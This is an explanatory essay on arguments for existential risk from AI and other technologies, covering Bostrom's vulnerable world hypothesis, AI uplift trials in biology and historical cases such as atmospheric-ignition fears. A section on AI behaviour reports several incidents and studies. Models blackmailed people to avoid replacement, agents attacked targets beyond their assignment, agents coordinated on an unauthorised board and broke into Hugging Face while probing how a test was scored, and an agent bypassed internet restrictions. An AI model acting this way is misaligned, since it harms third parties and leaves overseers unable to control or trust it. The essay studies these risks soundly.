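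The argument from large impacts is the weak argument that Zoellner criticised, and AI Impacts also answers it with the example of electricity. Expert opinion is a different kind of support because it doesn't describe how AI could cause harm. Its value depends on how well the experts forecast, and AI Impacts knew of no group that had shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead. One reader added that slightly rewording a question had moved experts' forecasts of AI progress by twenty years.

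Grace and Nathan Young also tried the arguments on the American public. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace described the survey as small and scrappy and its results as "very confusing", so they ran it four times. PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, puts the number of participants at about 570 and reports that people who saw counterarguments next to the arguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percent. Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a change this small may be due more to the questionnaire's design than to the arguments.

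### Systems that nobody understands

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the argument from opacity in four steps. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works. Modern AI systems are an exception, because they are black boxes even to their developers. Technology that nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted effects. If the technology is also very powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

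An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what load would break it, including loads nobody has tried. A developer who doesn't understand an AI system has to rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought of.

The main objection is that people often use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Trial and error is still common in drug development, and clinical trials make up for much of the missing knowledge. The comparison is fair, but trials are reliable because a patient's liver works the same way whether or not a doctor is watching. An AI system that can tell a test from real use might behave differently during the test. Opacity matters most when this is possible, because developers then need some way to examine its internal workings.

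Grace and colleagues also point out that the argument doesn't show how severe the unwanted effects would be. Even if opaque systems were ten times as likely as other technologies to have unwanted effects, it wouldn't follow that any of those effects would threaten humanity. Opacity makes a catastrophe harder to rule out, but the argument still needs an account of how one would happen.

### A more intelligent second species

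According to the second-species argument, humans dominate other animals because we think and cooperate better than they do. On this view, AI will in effect be another species, with abilities superior to ours, so it will dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees.

This inductive analogy depends on a connection between intelligence and control, which critics have attacked. Carlsmith, who shares the underlying worry, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts similarly observes that elephants haven't defeated beetles. Grace's account of the Manhattan Project suggests that humans owe their position mostly to shared knowledge built up over generations, which would explain these cases.

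If our power comes from shared knowledge, that weakens the analogy with chimpanzees less than it seems to. Chimpanzees can't use what humans have learned, but AI systems already have access to much of it because they train on an enormous amount of human writing. They still lack our place in society, including legal rights, property and other people's trust, and humans can decide whether to grant these.

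Carlsmith's more important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to guide human evolution, while developers choose how to train their systems and whether to use them. In Bartha's terms, this is a known difference that might break the connection. Whether it does depends on how much control training gives developers, which is the same question the difficulty claim is about.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) also rejected the biology in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* essay, writing that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for instance, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species. The example shows that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, but it is hardly reassuring. The plants had no goals at all, so a new arrival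 can evidently be deadly just by changing the conditions that others depend on.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues also argued that people would have many chances to intervene. They wrote that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering the environment. AI systems can't yet do any of these on their own. They need people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and lay cables, so an intelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. It could manage without us only if the whole chain from mine to data centre were automated. It could kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Both would require a long series of human decisions, and people could stop at any of them.

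In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the checkpoints into those before and after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything. They thought the later ones were nearly useless, because a superintelligent system could earn or steal money, persuade people to help it, break into protected networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

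Much of this reply's strength comes from the definition. Carlsmith warned against moving from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable". A system between the two might well fail at one of the checkpoints, and it might also be the first that people have to deal with.

The earlier checkpoints looked more promising to Swoboda and colleagues, but only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then cooperate to stop. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and tools for explaining what happens inside a system can give plausible but misleading answers. Swoboda and colleagues added that no leading company joined the six-month pause for which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works there.)

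Even if the checkpoints would work, they are an odd reason not to regulate AI. A checkpoint can prevent something only if someone there has the authority to say no, which is roughly what premise 1 of the box argument requires. Richards and colleagues supported some precautions, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They objected that making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms.

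Swoboda and colleagues call this the distraction argument and find little evidence for it. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur, and a few examples can't rule it out. But the argument is about how governments should spend their time, so even if it is correct, it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

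Another argument is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice, so it is enough to work on those. If "human failings" covers every bad decision about a technology, the claim is true but uninformative about AI in particular. If the term means something narrower, it may miss some dangers, such as separate discoveries that are harmless until somebody combines them. Working out which failings matter most also requires studying how a catastrophe might happen.

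### What AI systems have done outside their instructions

Most of these arguments were made when there was little AI behaviour to examine. There is now much more, but it bears on only some of Carlsmith's claims.

Developers' own risk ratings mainly concern feasibility, meaning what a system could do in the wrong hands. They don't show what it will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

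Anthropic looked at that question in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 leading models in fictional companies. Some of the models learned that the company was about to replace them, or that its plans conflicted with the goal they had been given. Models from every developer in the study blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in at least some cases. This is evidence that systems can act against their employers to protect a goal, as Carlsmith expected. But Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such behaviour in real use, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is.

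The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI systems would stay within an assignment. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. This supports the difficulty claim, because the more capable system broke the limits more often. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, the targets were simulated, and OpenAI's filters against dangerous requests were switched off.

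In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

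The incident weakens one of Grace's objections. She had suggested that systems with short-term goals would have little reason to seize resources, but these agents broke into a company for the sake of a test. They also cooperated on a large scale, which Carlsmith listed as a possible advantage of AI systems in a struggle for power. But working out how a test is scored is very different from trying to rule the world, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

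People stopped the agents, but not quickly. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests had been set up incorrectly, so human error was at least partly to blame. A system that attacks a real company because its testers mistook the company for a practice target may not be seeking power. But the case shows that isolation, one of the simplest safeguards, can fail at a careful company.

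These incidents don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because developers run agents in enormous numbers and the news doesn't cover the runs without problems.

The best evidence for the superforecasters' optimism is that OpenAI later held back, at least for a time, after safety problems with its models. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused other work with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Swoboda and colleagues had doubted that a leading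 company would hold back when the stakes were high.

But OpenAI was responding to failures it could see. Carlsmith also worried about systems that behave well for years because breaking the rules is not yet worth the risk of being caught. We can't learn whether such systems exist by counting the incidents that developers detect.

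## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

AI could also help end the world without pursuing any goal of its own, by helping people make something else that could end it. This is one case of a more general worry that somebody will eventually invent something civilisation cannot survive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this worry most fully, comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than care, and nobody can put a ball back. His argument covers every possible invention, not only the three fields of research Joy had warned about.

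### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No police force prevents every murder, for example.
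2. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The box argument is about the end of the world, but Bostrom's hypothesis is about "devastation", which is a lower threshold. He defines it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Civilisation might recover from devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention can cause extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, but he chose the lower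 threshold because he thought it was enough to justify drastic precautions.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, since the world might leave the default condition in time.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

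Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose that he and Albert Einstein then convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the expelled students would wonder what the government was hiding. Eventually some of them would work it out, and so would scientists abroad.

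The government could try to remove the ingredients instead. But no civilisation can do without metal, and broken glass would lie around the countryside for years after a ban. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb any more.

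A small proportion of destructive people would be enough to cause this. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 of them today. Each would have to destroy only one city, and they wouldn't need to cooperate.

The danger depends on how destructive the technology is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. But if the same five people could release a germ that killed billions, a single success would cause a global catastrophe.

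The easy nukes example is a good reply to anyone who says that people have always coped with new technology. Treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine, but they could do so only because the materials happen to be so hard to make. Still, the example is imaginary, like the lethal box, so it is not evidence that any such technology exists.

### Danger from ordinary motives

Bostrom uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for a technology that makes mass destruction too easy. He describes three other types, in which people with ordinary motives do the damage.

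In a "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), powerful states have an incentive to attack. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's missile submarines, so an attacker would have faced retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped largely unharmed, and fear alone could have led both sides to rush into war.

In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), a great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined effect is devastating, though none of them could cause it alone. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the Earth would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, with people driving cars and burning coal for the same reasons as now.

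In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into a strange form of matter. Everyone involved acts responsibly and would go ahead even with perfect coordination, because they have misjudged the risk. Physicists consider this disaster extremely unlikely, as the Brookhaven report explained. Bostrom adds that their analysis could contain a hidden error, as the calculations for the Castle Bravo bomb test did.

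### Four responses and their price

Because the hypothesis is conditional on continued development and on the default condition, Bostrom can list four ways to make a vulnerable world safe.

The first is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping it altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate forever. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making nuclear bombs easier to build.

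Another response is to change people's motives. This could help a lot if the danger came from two hostile governments, but not much against easy nukes. Suppose that 8,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and nobody knows whether it would take one of them, a hundred or several thousand to succeed. Changing the minds of half of them helps only if it would take more than 4,000. Bostrom assumes that the number required is about as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and likewise for each other tenfold range. He therefore estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

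That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse such a system.

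Bostrom admits that the downsides could be severe. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show that a better way was possible. These systems also take years to build, while a black ball might come with only days of warning, so they would have to exist before anyone knew which danger they were needed to stop. Even an unused surveillance system might make oppression more likely, though he adds that a system built carefully in calm times could keep a more dangerous one from being built in a crisis.

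The Panopticon goes much further than premise 1 of the box argument, which concerns control over one dangerous technology. It would give governments control over everybody, in case a dangerous technology appeared. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, but these would protect only against particular black balls.

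*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls but rejects worldwide surveillance as a remedy. One reader replied that this did not really contradict Bostrom. The essayist responded by quoting Bostrom's summary, where he writes that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both were partly right, because Bostrom does make this claim in the summary, but he does not judge in the paper whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its harms.

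The remedy would give states much more power over people, on the assumption that this would make the world safer. But states built 70,000 nuclear warheads, and Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. Constant surveillance might also radicalise some of the people under it, and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

### A thousand draws

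Bostrom does not estimate how likely a black ball is, but simple arithmetic shows how a small danger adds up. If each draw has probability *p* of producing a black ball, the chance of at least one in *n* draws is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so a danger that looks negligible on each draw is more likely than not to occur at least once in 1,000 draws.

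The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that *p* never changes and that no invention protects against another. Dropping these assumptions changes the result greatly, even if the chance that the first draw is black stays at one in a thousand.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|
| Each draw independently has a 0.1% chance | 63% |
| There is a 90% chance that no ball is black, and a 10% chance that each draw has a 1% chance | 10% |
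| The chance starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its value with each draw | 10% |
| The chance starts at 0.1% and grows by a thousandth of its value with each draw | 82% |
| Earlier inventions protect against half of the black balls | 39% |

The draws are not independent if nobody knows what kind of urn it is. In the table's second row, either all the draws are safe or disaster is almost certain, so more draws add little to the overall risk once a dangerous urn would already have produced a disaster. A long run of harmless draws is then evidence that the urn is safe. Draws can also be linked because one discovery leads to others. Bostrom suggests imagining elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling one out drags several more along.

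A constant *p* assumes that people draw blindly. Bostrom admits that this is unrealistic, and proposes that the balls have textures that give some clue to their colours. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the recent example of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Several scientists who had been working towards them came to fear that immune systems would not recognise the bacteria, explained the danger in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. But foresight lowers *p* only if everybody who can draw a dangerous ball agrees to leave it alone. And *p* could rise instead if more advanced science gives access to more destructive forces.

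Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy calls into question the last assumption, that no invention protects against another, because societies respond to threats. Bostrom answers that protection may come too late or never. He doubts, for instance, that a full technical defence against nuclear weapons is possible. The order of inventions therefore matters, and a vaccine is far more valuable if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it.

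One reader of Nielsen's essay thought that only biotechnology and nanotechnology could plausibly produce a black ball, unless scientists are deeply wrong about the laws of physics. Those are large fields, and one black ball is enough for the hypothesis. But the chance of drawing it soon depends on how many other balls there are. If one ball in a million is black, a thousand draws have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Under the hypothesis, a black ball will appear at some point, but that could be next year or in ten thousand years, so the hypothesis is not a reason for urgency without evidence about particular technologies.

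### AI as a way to draw faster

AI plays only a small part in Bostrom's paper. It monitors the camera footage in the Panopticon, and it is one of several technologies that might encourage states to strike first. In a note, he adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could force the leading developer to either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless, a situation that would be a Type-2a vulnerability.

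The catastrophic tools argument, one of the ten on AI Impacts' list, gives AI a much larger role. In this argument, AI speeds up research, so people draw balls from the urn faster. AI also lets people with less training use others' inventions, so more of the apocalyptic residual could do serious harm.

Speed alone would not change the 63 percent chance in a thousand draws. But if AI compressed a century of discoveries into ten years, governments would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each one. AI also speeds up protective research. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to help develop medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Whether AI raises or lowers the total danger depends on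 which inventions come first and how widely people can use them.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen assumes that developers will eventually build superintelligent systems, and argues that the fundamental problem is the power these systems confer, whoever wields it. Such systems might discover a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. He therefore disagrees with the many people who hope that preventing misalignment would remove most of the danger.

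Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system to design a deadly virus. A real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and attacked people in Japan with sarin gas.

An aligned system would refuse to help, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. People want AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, because that brings great benefits. The same knowledge can be dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, made possible both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Armies and open-source developers may not accept the limits that a consumer company sets. Removing those limits is also cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model much more willing to help with pandemic agents.

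Nielsen also argues that alignment research may increase the danger, because it makes AI more useful and profitable and so speeds up development. He would rather see more work on preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

Readers raised several objections. One was that developers could align an AI system to a principle such as never developing technologies that human institutions cannot handle, since people had foreseen the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and mirror bacteria early. The principle would work for that system, but Nielsen argues that somebody else could build one without it.

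The same reader noted that AI could kill everyone without any new invention, if it ran enough robots and infrastructure and then cut off people's basic needs. Alignment would address that danger directly. Nielsen doesn't deny that AI might go out of control, only that the case for existential risk depends on it. Another reader agreed but replied that control is still central to deciding what to do. If people can control superintelligent AI, countries should coordinate its development, and if they can't, a pause might be better.

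Others argued that the defences Nielsen favours would protect humanity only temporarily, while an aligned superintelligence could do so permanently. One sceptic replied that the superintelligence would have to override existing governments to do this. That would be a form of Bostrom's global governance, with the same dangers.

Nielsen makes a strong case that alignment is not enough. His claim that alignment research does more harm than good is much weaker, because it depends on how much the research speeds up AI and how much danger it removes, and he doesn't measure either.

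He thinks the best objection is that institutions will deal with problems as they arise, as they did when the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer. He replies that technology can change too suddenly for this, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can fail to see a new technology coming, but governments later limited the bomb's spread.

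### What novices did in the laboratory

The claim that AI lets untrained people use dangerous technologies can be partly tested, and researchers have tested it most in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction except safety training and a short course on using AI. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

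Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 against 55 percent) and usually got further in the other tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for the models of that time.

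AI helped much more with tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a virology troubleshooting test reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 percent. The novices evidently left much of the models' ability unused.

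One explanation for the gap between the two kinds of study is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than reading. If so, better chatbots might not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what AI can now do for a novice. Accurate advice does not guarantee a successful experiment, however, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with novices using 2026 models.

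Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells even without AI. But over 90 percent of participants in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

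Developers have become more cautious but have not said that their models make such attacks easy. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes biosecurity experts' tests of several chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had volunteered ideas for an attack that he had not thought to ask about. The three companies replied that such answers repeated public information and did not enable real harm, though they acknowledged that risks remained.

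Anthropic later said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups of attackers. A trial with novices reveals little about the risk from such groups, because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

Even if AI helps novices a lot, the danger need not rise by the same amount. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Most outbreaks would also kill far fewer people than Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity.

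## Technologies that were feared in advance

Scientists have several times suspected that a technology they were developing might be one of Bostrom's black balls, and have tried to find out before going further. These cases come closest to testing the Pandora's box argument, because people had to judge the danger before they had any accidents to learn from.

### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a great deal of energy, which could heat the surrounding air and set off more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel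 to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, calculated that the disaster was extremely unlikely. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the result quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem more thoroughly, and in August 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

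Konopinski and his colleagues reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons. They compared the gain with the loss at different temperatures. Wherever they were unsure of a figure, they used the value that made a spreading fire more likely, assuming for example that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide. The loss was greater than the gain at every temperature, and still about 1.6 times as great at the most dangerous one, about a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further loss of energy, from electrons to light, would have put out the fire anyway. Even so, they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended more work.

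Joy's essay repeated the story that the physicists went ahead despite a three-in-a-million risk. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. In the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have accepted a risk of at most three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The 1946 report estimates a margin of safety, not a probability. The physicists probably did not knowingly accept a small chance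 of ending the world, because they thought they had ruled it out.

The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, briefly thought it had when he saw how long the flash lasted. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a planetary explosion would require twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

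### Castle Bravo

American bomb designers made a serious mistake less than eight years after the report on nitrogen. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it released 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers had counted on lithium-6 and expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But the lithium-7 produced large amounts of tritium, another fusion fuel.

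Radioactive ash from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, and that the fallout contaminated all 23 fishermen, one of whom died that September. The outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground.

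The fallout forecast also failed, although it was cautious. Kunkle and Ristvet's *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013) describes three safety margins that the forecasters added. They allowed twelve hours for the ash to come down instead of six, assumed that it would spread over a wider angle, and included smaller particles, which alone doubled the danger zone. But they also wrongly assumed that much of the debris would stay in the stratosphere, because nobody had been able to find more than about 5 percent of the debris from a similar explosion in 1952. The safety margins, which allowed for small numerical errors, did not protect against this mistake.

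Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and an error that large would have exceeded the smallest margin in the nitrogen calculation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas Bravo's designers gave their best estimate. Still, Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium rather than nitrogen.

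### What a one in a billion risk is worth

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening has assumed that the calculation is right. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the expert has calculated P(X|A), the probability of X given A. What everyone else wants to know is P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound:

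P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first part of the sum is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

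| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

A calculated risk of one in a trillion is no more reassuring than one in a billion if the argument behind it is no more reliable. Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong makes little difference when the calculated risk is large.

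One in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. An argument can go wrong in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a mistake in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Castle Bravo's designers understood nuclear physics but left an important reaction out of their model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside.

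Checking a calculation's arithmetic does not show that its formulas are right. Before the first atomic test, a colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check some arithmetic about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found no errors, but said he couldn't vouch for the formulas because nobody had done experiments at such high energies. The colleague said he only wanted the arithmetic checked.

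The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in an argument for safety leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe without the argument, and doesn't show that the danger is real. If they had little reason to expect a disaster, this number may be far lower than one in a thousand, and the expert's figure may be about right, as in the table's third row.

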